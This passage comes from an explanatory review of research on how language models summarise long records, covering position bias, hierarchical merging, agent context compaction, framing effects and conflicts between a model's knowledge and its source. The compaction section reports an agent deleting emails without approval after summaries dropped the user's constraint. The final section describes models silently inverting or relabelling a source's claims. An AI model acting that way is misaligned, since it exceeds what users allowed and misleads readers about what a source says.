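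The large gap on SummHay fits another result from Wan and colleagues. They gave the models one document, then two, and so on up to the full set, and scored each summary against the documents used. On the research papers, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered. They suggest that beyond a certain length a model shifts its attention towards the end of the input. But the inputs were a few thousand words at most, so these tests can't show where the shift would occur in a 600-page record.

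### Position bias in the checker

A model that neglects the middle of a source when writing a summary may also neglect it when checking one. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o check summaries that people had already labelled, and changed only the order of the source documents. Its balanced accuracy varied by 2.4 to 7.8 points, depending on the collection. On MultiNews, it scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing, with the articles in their original random order, and 60.0% with the most relevant article first. No order was best for every collection, but accuracy changed most on average when the relevant documents were in the middle.

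Checking a summary against one document at a time removes the checker's sensitivity to document order. MiniCheck, a small checker used this way, averaged 63.3%, close to the 64.1% for GPT-4o with the full source. Wan and colleagues recommend this approach and used MiniCheck for the main results above, so a checker that favours documents in certain positions can't have produced the U-shapes. However, the checker can't confirm a sentence that combines facts from two documents, and such sentences are common in summaries of long records.

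The checker's accuracy is the more serious weakness, since guessing scores 50%. Random mistakes by the checker would make a dip in the middle harder to see but wouldn't create one, so the pattern across several collections is better evidence than any single score.

### Telling a model where to look

The simplest remedy Wan and colleagues tried was adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Focus on the top documents". Asking GPT-4o to focus on the middle made its summaries more faithful to the middle document in two of the five collections. But these prompts did not reliably have the intended effect. The best result for the middle document came from the prompt to focus on the top on PubMed, and from the prompt to focus on the bottom on the news synthesis task.

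More elaborate remedies, including hierarchical merging, incremental updating, and combining summaries generated from every possible order of the documents, all did worse than the plain prompt on every collection. The last method also requires 120 summaries for just five documents. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary, which covered the first document, or to rewrite it around the newest one, so some summaries had nothing from the middle to score. Ravaut and colleagues had reported that merging and updating showed promise against neglect of the middle, especially on scientific papers, but they didn't measure faithfulness document by document. A method can bring more of the middle into a summary while reporting it less accurately.

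### Summaries built from summaries

The modern form of merging comes from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, which then had a 2,048-token window, to summarise whole novels this way. Three rounds of merging were enough even for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

The aim was to let people supervise a task too long for them to check in full. Someone judging a merged summary had to read only the few summaries it was made from, and could trace a single fact back down the tree to the page it came from. The researchers estimated that collecting training examples by having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

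About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary begins with his childhood in Hawaii and continues through law school, marriage and the primary contest with Hillary Clinton. The model's best summary, chosen by raters from six, begins with him winning the presidency in 2008. It may be accurate throughout, but it omits everything that led to his election.

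Wu and colleagues also point out that the model learned to merge summaries written by an earlier version of itself, but in use it merges its own. Its input therefore differs from what it trained on, and the difference grows towards the end of the book and the top of the tree. They didn't measure the effect, but it could make later rounds less reliable than the first.

When Chang and colleagues compared merging with updating, their annotators marked 353 confusing passages in GPT-4's merged summaries and 840 in its updated ones. Merging produced fewer problems of every type except contradictions, which were about equally common. Most of the problems were gaps, such as a character who appears without introduction or an event whose cause is missing. But annotators preferred the level of detail in the updated summaries in 83% of comparisons, against 11% for the merged ones. Overall, they narrowly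 preferred the merged summaries, by 54% to 44%.

The number of rounds mattered more for updating a running summary than for merging separate ones. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries by the share of sentences that contained nothing confusing. An average book splits into 93 pieces of 2,048 tokens, and at that size Claude 2 scored 78.6 for updating and 91.1 for merging. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, a book needs only three, and updating rose to 90.9 while merging barely changed, at 90.3. So updating seems to lose quality because the summary is revised so many times.

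These scores measure how well the summary reads, not how faithful it is. Chang and colleagues noticed that Claude 2, given 88,000-token pieces, left out important material from the beginning or middle of books. In Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a multigenerational family novel, it omitted the first generation's story entirely. Such omissions could hardly affect the score, because a smooth summary of two thirds of a novel has no confusing sentences. Using larger pieces had reduced the damage from repeated revision but caused the model to neglect the early and middle parts again.

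### Whether merging adds errors

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, start from the concern that merging can amplify unsupported claims. If the first summary of a piece contains a false statement, the model treats it as fact in the next round because it no longer has the page that would contradict it. They assume this and don't measure it directly, but their experiments include the comparison that would show it. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 151 sets of US court documents averaging 156,000 tokens and 194 recent books averaging 133,000.

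Their remedy was to bring the source back in at every round. A separate program picked out key sentences, which the model received either alongside the summaries it was merging or in place of them. The table gives two automatic scores for the larger model. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports the summary. PRISMA compares the summary's facts with those in an expert's summary, so it measures coverage as well as accuracy.

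| Method | Court cases, AlignScore | Court cases, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, source cut to fit | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging, passages alongside summaries | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Merging, passages in place of summaries | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |

Merging barely lowered AlignScore for the larger model, which only weakly supports the idea that merging amplifies errors. The drop was bigger for the smaller model, at 6.4 points on court cases and 4.9 on books. Merging did better on PRISMA in every comparison, but the single pass missed any text beyond the model's 128,000-token window. The comparison would be fairer with a model whose window held the whole source.

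The last row shows that a support score can be misleading on its own. Merging source passages instead of summaries gave the highest AlignScores in the table but by far the lowest PRISMA score on books. The summaries stayed close to the source but gave too much space to casual dialogue and scene descriptions and too little to the main events.

Ou and Lapata checked summaries of one novel by hand. The book fully supported 59.1% of the claims in the summary made by merging earlier summaries, and 72.7% when source passages were merged alongside them. A summary written in a single pass reached 60.0%. It had fewer claims that contradicted the book than the summary merged without passages (20.0% against 27.3%), but more that were absent from it. The percentages for the two merged summaries fit about 22 claims each, which would make the improvement a difference of three claims. One novel can't settle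 whether adding passages helps, but it does address the right problem, because the model can compare an earlier summary with the text behind it.

Errors can also build up without any compression. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item began with a lorry driver fined after his load fell and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round a bus was fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. Chains through French lost facts several times more slowly. The experiment is only an analogy for repeated summarising, because the texts had 100 to 200 words and real records are not summarised 100 times. It does show that a fluent sentence can reverse the original's meaning without any single step looking absurd.

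### Agents that summarise their own history

The best recent evidence on repeated summaries comes from AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out long tasks. When an agent's history nears the limit of its context window, the software has a model summarise the history, deletes the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Two 2026 studies examined what information is lost in the process.

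In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, which limit how an agent does a task without being the task itself. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint. Repeating the constraint in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all.

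Researchers inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens and tested several compaction methods. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% in one kind of history and 6.7% in another. On one set of histories, methods that kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens kept far fewer at 100,000. In a further test on 126 naturally occurring constraints from coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

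Wang and colleagues also put the same constraint at the start, middle or end of the history. Most language models retained it better the later it appeared. The researchers think this is because the instruction to summarise comes right after the history, so later constraints are closer to it. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens improved retention of constraints at the start and in the middle but not at the end, which fits that explanation.

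The summary studies by Ravaut, Chhabra and Wan and their colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures can't show how strongly a current model neglects the middle of a record. The newer result suggests that position bias persists, but in a different pattern. That result comes mostly from small or mid-sized open models summarising conversations, and it measures only whether a constraint survived, not how accurately models report the middle.

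Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested stronger models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). In one task, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared once, in the first message. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models had been prompted to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

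Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since each summary is made from the previous one and lost rules are not restored. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models. The later figures probably come mostly from the GPT models, which went through 15 to 28 summaries per run when compaction started earliest and lost more rules than Claude from the start.

Salle and colleagues also took 44 real coding sessions and listed 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as parts of the code the agent shouldn't touch. Limits on the work were therefore about six times as likely to disappear as the requirements. The researchers think that models keep what they need to continue the task, and that an agent can often recover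 a missing goal from its files but not a missing prohibition.

The rates for an agent's notes to itself don't transfer to summaries of inquiry reports, which have a different purpose. The pattern is still a warning, because an exception in a report is much like an exclusion in a set of instructions, and readers can follow the main argument without the exception.

### An exception through three passes

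Suppose the record of an inquiry into a fishing ban is 1,000,000 tokens long, and one paragraph in the middle exempts people who depend on fishing to live. A model summarises the record in parts, then merges those summaries into one.

1. A program cuts the record into 100 pieces of 10,000 tokens, and the model summarises each in 500 tokens. That leaves 50,000 tokens.
2. The model merges the summaries ten at a time into ten new summaries of 500 tokens. That leaves 5,000 tokens.
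3. The model merges those ten into one summary.

If each pass keeps the exemption with probability 0.9, it reaches the final summary with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 0.73. A loss of one in ten per pass becomes a loss of more than one in four. If the record has 20 such exceptions, the final summary keeps about 15 of them on average, and it keeps all 20 only about once in 560 attempts.

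With incremental updating, the model would revise the summary 99 times after adding an exception from the first of the 100 pieces. Even if each revision kept the exception with probability 0.99, it would still be in the final summary with probability 0.37.

A single pass would avoid these repeated losses if the model could take in the whole record, but it might attend less to the middle. Suppose it kept an exception near either end with probability 0.9 and one in the middle with probability 0.6. Merging would then raise the probability for the middle from 0.6 to 0.73 and lower it for the ends from 0.9 to 0.73. These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on the model and the record. A model could also merge all 100 summaries at once, since 50,000 tokens now fit easily into one window. That would take two passes instead of three and raise the probability to 0.81, provided that the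 larger merge keeps exceptions as reliably as the smaller ones.

The multiplication assumes that the passes are independent, which here means that an exemption that survived the first pass has the same chance in the second as any other exemption had in the first. Without that assumption, the formula is

P(survives) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ is the chance that the second pass keeps an exemption that the first has kept, and p₃ is the chance that the third keeps one that survived both.

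The passes are probably not independent, because the same model makes every selection. If it rates an exception as minor, it will probably drop it on the first pass, and if it rates it as important, it will probably keep it on every pass. Suppose half of the exceptions are certain to survive any pass and the other half have an 80% chance. The average survival rate for a pass over all of them is still 90%, but after three passes 75.6% survive, compared with 72.9% if every exception had a 90% chance on each pass. More uneven chances raise the figure further, up to 90% if the model always keeps nine exceptions in ten and always drops the tenth.

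The figures from Salle and colleagues show a similar pattern. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, and the tenth still had 36%. If every later summary had kept only 69% of what was left, the tenth would have had under 3%. Rules that got through the first summary were much more likely to get through the next. Similarly, when Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific findings repeatedly, almost all the distortion came in the first round.

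Other factors lower the chance that the exemption survives. When the model merges summaries, it sees the exemption in a shortened form, perhaps separated from the claim it limits. "Except those who depend on it" means little if the ban itself is in another summary, so the model may drop it as unclear. As Wu and colleagues point out, the model is also working on text unlike its training material at the upper levels of the tree. The true figure could therefore be above or below 0.73, and only a test that follows particular exceptions through each pass of a real record could show which.

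One remedy is to keep exceptions in a separate list, outside the chain of summaries. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any side constraint into a list, and attach the list to every summary. The lists kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of history, and agents followed 93% to 96% of them. An exception on such a list has to be selected only once instead of three times. This would be harder with long documents. An agent's constraints come from a few user messages, but an inquiry record could have exceptions on any page, and far too many to attach in full. Wang and colleagues tested the list only on agents and conversations.

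## Emphasis, framing and their effect on readers

Suppose the exemption for people who live by fishing reaches the final summary. The summary could mention it in four words at the end of a long sentence or give it the whole first paragraph. Both versions include the exemption and make no unsupported claims, so they could have the same precision and coverage. But readers would get different ideas of what the inquiry found.

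The difference is one of emphasis, which is the weight a summary gives each part of its source compared with the weight that part has in the source:

emphasis on a part = the part's share of the summary ÷ its weight in the source

A value of 1 means a part takes up the same proportion of the summary as it does of the source, and a value of 3 means it takes up three times that proportion. Emphasis is one element of framing, the impression a summary gives through its selection, order, proportion and wording.

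### Choosing the right weight

The formula needs a figure for a part's weight in the source, and length is the easiest one to get. Suppose the fish essay has 10,000 words, and 400 of them, or 4%, are about the exception in statement 5. If a 200-word summary has 12 words about the exception, that is 6% of the summary, so the emphasis is 1.5. If the summary instead opens with 50 words about the exception, the emphasis is 6.25, and a reader could take the essay to be mainly about fishing communities.

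The length of a passage is a poor guide to its importance. An author may use 3,000 words to answer an objection she rejects and state her conclusion in one sentence. Transcripts and hospital notes contain repetition, so a summary that weights points by length favours whoever spoke longest or copied the most.

Importance to the author is a better standard for an essay or a judgment, where one writer makes one argument. Careful readers still sometimes disagree about what the author cared about most.

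A public consultation has no single author whose emphasis a summary can follow. Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a road to cars and gets 1,000 replies, 800 in favour at ten words each and 200 against at 100 words each. The opponents have written 20,000 of the 28,000 words, so they should get 357 words of a 500-word summary if space is divided by length, but 100 if it is divided by the number of people holding each view. If one of the opposing replies is from the fire station, whose engines use the road every day, dividing by number of people gives that reply half a word, although it may be the most important one the council receives.

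Another weakness of head counts is that 600 of the supporters may have sent the same letter from a campaign website, and it isn't obvious whether to count those letters as 600 opinions or one.

A summary can avoid part of this problem by including the numbers. If it states that 800 of 1,000 replies supported the closure, it can use most of its space for the opponents' reasons without misleading readers about how many opponents there were.

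### Changes of tone in summaries of reviews and interviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports the most quoted figures on framing. On average across the models tested, 26.42% of summaries changed the sentiment of the source and 10.12% favoured its early content.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentiment of each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. A summary's sentiment counted as changed if its label differed from the source's. Each source was also cut into three equal parts, and a program scored how similar the summary was to each part. A summary counted as favouring early content if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle part by more than 0.05.

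The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews averaging 2,180 tokens (roughly 1,600 words) and 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews averaging 1,166 tokens (roughly 900 words). These are far shorter than the records people most need summarised. The table combines figures from *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, with figures for two models that Alessa and colleagues added after peer review.

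| Model | Reviews, sentiment changed | Reviews, early content favoured | Interviews, sentiment changed | Interviews, early content favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 7.6% | 24.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 7.0% | 21.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 7.4% | 22.1% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 5.4% | 26.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 19.6% | 45.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 23.7% | 41.9% | 17.6% |

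The headline figure of 26.42% is the plain average of the twelve sentiment figures. With only the first four models, that average was 21.86%, and the average for early content was 5.94%. Adding Qwen3 and Gemma 3 raised both averages, so the headline figure depends heavily on which models are included. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards.

Most of the changes were also mild. In the earlier version, which breaks them down by direction, the most common change in the review summaries was from positive to neutral. Depending on the model, 3.7% to 4.0% of the review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the interviews, most changes were from neutral to negative or from negative to neutral.

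Some of the changes may come from the labelling. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewers' own star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary of that review were unrelated, then up to

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 15.4%

of pairs could get different labels with no real change of tone. Three of the six models have rates of about 15% on the reviews. The true error is probably smaller, because a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label in the same way, and because star ratings don't always match what people write. But 15% is close enough to the lowest figures in the table that they say little by themselves.

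One of the printed examples shows why even a real change of sentiment may not be an error. A customer praises a Samsung tablet at length for its wallpapers, apps and light weight, complains about the storage, and ends by saying he is returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the praise briefly, lists the faults and reports the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counts as a change of sentiment. The summary is too negative for a review with so much praise, but it seems to reflect what mattered most to the customer, since he returned the tablet.

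The paper's peer reviewers raised the same problem. One argued that highlighting some parts of a text, or shifting its tone slightly, can be reasonable editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts where such judgment shouldn't apply. A review has one writer, whose sentiment the summary should keep, and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor accepted the point about reviews but rejected the one about interviews, noting that if all parts were equally valid there would be no reason to summarise. The editor has the better argument about interviews. A guest's opening pleasantries don't deserve as much space as her answer to the main question, so a summary that resembles the first third less than the middle third isn't necessarily worse.

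The same reviewer also pointed out that the study did not include human summaries. Alessa and colleagues answered that nobody can hire people to summarise at the scale on which companies now use models, so the useful question is whether the models' own rate is acceptable. That answer is reasonable for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, but it leaves open whether 26% is high compared with the rate in human summaries.

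They also tried 18 remedies, and none worked on everything. One method summarised the beginning, middle and end of each source separately, gave each about a third of the space, and combined the results. With Llama 3 8B on the reviews, this made the summaries resemble the whole source more closely, but the share favouring early content rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Another method added an instruction to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment. This made no real difference to sentiment changes, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% on the reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on the interviews. On the reviews, it also more than tripled the share favouring early content, to 22.9%.

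### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

A summary can keep the overall sentiment of its source and still push readers towards one interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, call a summary framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretive lens, which may come from selective emphasis or omission, loaded wording, or a suggestion about who is to blame. In their example, a BBC journalist reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model summarising the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over its meat. The model's sentence omits the study and the species, and the word "scandal" influences how readers interpret the rest.

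Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, including GPT-2, GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Each summary was a single sentence, so the system had to choose one thing to emphasize. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not, and the study used the majority label.

A linguist who specialises in framing labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. The expert labels agreed with the majority vote at a kappa of 0.62. When the models had said "framed", the expert agreed 77.8% of the time. When they had said "not framed", the expert judged the summary framed in 16.3% of cases. The researchers used these two figures to correct the rate for each system. If the models labelled a share p of its summaries as framed, then

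framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

The rate must therefore be between 16.3% and 77.8%, whatever the system writes. For the journalists, it was about 53% on political news, which implies a p of about 60%, and 31% on health and science, which implies a p of about 24%.

Many of the larger models framed more often than the journalists, especially on political news, where nearly all of them exceeded the journalists' 53%. Many also exceeded 31% on health and science. The smaller models often framed less than the journalists, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn that some of their sentences were too poor to express a frame. Models with further training on the BBC summaries framed less than the same models without it, by 8 to 19 points. This suggests that much of the difference is house style, which a model can learn from examples.

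These results show only a limited amount about faithfulness because only the summaries were labelled. If a BBC article is itself an exposé, a summary that calls the affair a scandal is both framed and faithful. Measuring unfaithful framing would require labelling the articles too, as Alessa and colleagues did for sentiment, and counting only the frames that the summaries added or removed. The correction also uses the same two figures for every system. If the three labelling models make different mistakes on GPT-4's sentences than on GPT-2's, the comparison between the two systems is off by an unknown amount.

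### Minority views in summaries of many opinions

In summaries of consultations, the main question is how many people hold each view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions. These came from 300 different Americans on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and online identity. The models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time.

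To score the summaries, the researchers first had 4,500 other people each write their own opinion on one of the questions, then rate a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion and on three other qualities. They trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score every summary against each of the opinions behind it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's scores had a moderate correlation with people's ratings, about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

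Average scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. The paper's introduction lists bias from the order of the opinions as a finding, but its analysis reports no meaningful effect of order. The lack of an order effect differs from most earlier results on position, perhaps because opinions from separate people have no beginning or end to favour.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Every model's summaries represented participants who said yes less well than the rest. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (about two thirds of a point on the raters' scale, which is out of 5) and about 0.02 on AI (about a sixth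 of a point).

Some of the people who believed they were in a minority had written only that they weren't sure about tariffs, which is a common view. The researchers therefore also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI for help with brewing kombucha. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two groups barely overlapped. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the larger gaps aren't due to group size.

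Whether these gaps are errors depends on how much weight a summary should give each opinion. A summary of 1,000 replies can reasonably leave out the kombucha brewer but not a reason shared by 100 people, and an average gap doesn't distinguish between these omissions. Scoring each summary against every opinion also assumes that it should represent everyone, which no short summary could do. The study had no human summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether a civil servant would have represented the minority better. Its evidence does support the weaker conclusion that people who hold an unusual view should expect a model's summary to represent them less well.

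### What people buy after a reframed review

Alessa and colleagues tested how readers respond to changes of emphasis in a study of 70 people. They picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative product review positive, and looked for extreme changes, according to UC San Diego's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Participants made some choices after reading original reviews and others after reading the reframed summaries. They chose to buy in 83.7% of cases after a summary and in 52.3% after an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after a summary.

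The paper's published abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading the summary, and the university's account repeats this. But 32 is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%, both rounded. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy.

The chi-squared value of 78 that Alessa and colleagues report for the difference also overstates the evidence. In a comparison of two groups with two outcomes, chi-squared can't exceed the number of observations, so the test must have counted choices rather than the 70 people. A value of 78 with these percentages implies nearly 700 choices, or about ten per person. The test treats these choices as independent, but ten choices by one shopper aren't. A gap this large would probably still be significant in a stricter test.

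The choice of summaries limits the result more. A positive text about a product will sell it better than a negative one, regardless of who wrote them. The experiment shows how much a summary can affect purchases when it reverses a review's verdict, but such reversals were rare. If 4% of review summaries turn positive and each raises purchases by 31 points, the average effect over all reviews is about 1.2 points. The more common change from positive to neutral would probably lower purchases.

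It isn't settled whether AI summaries of shop reviews mostly inflate sentiment or tone it down. Quan, in a set of conference slides titled *Soft Deception by Design*, concludes that they systematically inflate it, most of all where buyers have the least reliable information. In Alessa and colleagues' study, models mostly toned praise down, but they summarised one review at a time. Shops usually summarise all of a product's reviews together, which may not produce the same bias.

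### What people think after a framed account

Two larger experiments measured opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Each person read accounts from Wikipedia or one of three GPT-4o versions. One prompt told the model to act as a historian and teacher, and the other two gave it liberal or conservative opinions. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

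| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

On average, readers of the default version gave answers a tenth of a point more liberal than readers of Wikipedia did. A random reader of the default version would give a more liberal answer than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers could not detect this effect in any one group when they looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. The liberal version moved all three groups, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

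Shu and colleagues call the texts factually accurate summaries. But the article describes only giving GPT-4o a role and a topic, with no document to condense, so the model seems to have written from its training data. If so, there was no source for the accounts to be unfaithful to. The comparison text, from Wikipedia, has its own framing, so the difference of a tenth of a point doesn't show which account leans. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that two accurate accounts of the same events can leave readers with slightly different political views.

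In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the effect of each kind of summary on attitudes, in standard deviations, compared with a page without one. A positive number is a shift in favour.

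| What the researchers measured | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Summaries stressing harms and summaries stressing benefits shifted attitudes in opposite directions by about the same amount. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Position on the page had a small effect. A summary stressing harms shifted attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more when it appeared at the top than in the middle, and the corresponding difference for benefits was too small to be reliable.

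The researchers decided which side each summary would take, so the experiment measures how a slanted summary affects readers, not how often a model slants a summary by itself. People moved towards the summary's side even though the other search results were on the same page. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue and on people who trusted AI more.

### From short texts to long records

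No participant in these experiments read a summary of anything longer than a product review. The effect of emphasis may be larger for a 600-page record, because heavier compression leaves more choice about what to stress and readers have less to check the summary against. Xu and colleagues' participants could look at other search results, while someone reading the summary of an inquiry usually has only the summary. If people who know little about a subject are easier to sway, readers who haven't opened the record should be too.

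There are also reasons to think the effect could be smaller in practice. The shoppers were making imaginary purchases, and Shu and colleagues' participants gave their opinions right after reading each account, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted a week. A judge or an official reads more slowly, has colleagues who know the case, and often has to defend a decision to people who disagree with it. It is unknown whether the effect on such readers is larger or smaller than the figures above.

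Measures of emphasis also fail for very long documents. A 600-page inquiry may praise the nurses, condemn the managers and leave open what the minister knew. GPT-4o-mini could label the inquiry "negative", but that label would fit a summary about the managers and one about the minister equally well.

An evaluator could use the emphasis formula instead. Suppose that before anyone has seen a summary, the inquiry's chair gives the managers' failures 60% of the weight, staffing levels 30% and one nurse's misconduct 10%. The evaluator then matches each sentence of a 1,000-word summary to one of these topics and finds 300 words on the managers, 200 on staffing and 500 on the nurse. The emphasis is 0.5 for the managers, 0.67 for staffing and 5 for the nurse. A newspaper working from this summary would probably lead with the nurse's misconduct.

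Testing how such a summary affects its readers would require a comparison group that already knows the record, as Kim and colleagues' annotators knew their books. The inquiry's own staff, or people who sat through the hearings, could answer a few questions about who was responsible and how seriously. The same questions could go to people who had read only the summary. If the summary's readers blamed the nurse and those who knew the record blamed the managers, the summary would have misled them, even if a checker had found support for every sentence.

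## When the model disagrees with the source

Suppose a leaflet tells parents that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. Doctors advise putting babies to sleep on their backs because this lowers the risk of sudden infant death, and that advice will have appeared many times in a large language model's training data. If the model's summary says the leaflet recommends sleeping on the back, the summary gives good advice but misreports the leaflet.

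Most of the unsupported claims described earlier were errors, in which a model lost track of who did what or mixed up two passages. This section covers overrides, in which the model may have processed the source's claim correctly but reported something else because the claim conflicts with its training. Saying that a model "disagrees" with a source is shorthand for this conflict and doesn't imply that the model has opinions.

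Researchers first studied conflicts between a model's knowledge and its source text in question answering. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France after a text that says it is London, and cites earlier findings that models often answer from memory instead of from the text. The *FaithEval* tests include texts that contradict common knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that these conflicts lowered performance on every kind of task except those that required no knowledge.

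### What the reader can see

Some overrides are easier to see than others. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorts summaries into eight types, one of which is a plain faithful report. The table lists the other seven roughly from most to least visible, using invented summaries of the leaflet as examples.

| Response | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate disclaimer | "The leaflet says babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: doctors advise the opposite.]" | The claim, and that the model's information differs |
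| Refusal | "I can't summarise this leaflet." | That there is a problem, but not what the leaflet claims |
| Added correction | "The leaflet recommends stomach sleeping. However, babies are safer on their backs." | Both views, though the second may seem to be the leaflet's |
| Reframing | "This satirical leaflet recommends stomach sleeping." | The claim, but not that the leaflet means it |
| Added hedge | "The leaflet suggests that stomach sleeping may be safest." | A weaker claim than the leaflet makes |
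| Inserted label | "The leaflet discusses the debunked idea that stomach sleeping is safest." | A judgment that may seem to be the leaflet's |
| Silent inversion | "The leaflet says babies sleep most safely on their backs." | The opposite of the claim, with no sign of a change |

How to rank hedges and labels is debatable. "Debunked" is easier to notice than "suggests", but a reader who takes the word to be the leaflet's own will think the leaflet warns against stomach sleeping. A hedge does not reverse the claim in this way. Zahraei and colleagues count only the plain report and the separate disclaimer as faithful.

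### Two versions of the same document

A single wrong summary can't show whether the model made an error or overrode the source. To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues created FAITHCONFLICT, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents that are identical except for the central claim. One document in each pair makes a claim that models generally accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other makes a claim they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

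The documents average 264 words. Each presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions, so that a model can't dismiss it as obviously unreliable. The pairs fall into three groups:

- 386 on safety topics, meaning health and scientific misinformation and prejudiced claims about groups of people
- 248 on plain facts and mathematics
- 306 on contested subjects in history, morality, politics and science

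The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, some of them from different stages of the same model's training. They asked each for a one-sentence summary of every document. Another model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, then assigned each summary to one of the eight types. The main measure is

gap = share of agreeable claims reported faithfully − share of disagreeable claims reported faithfully

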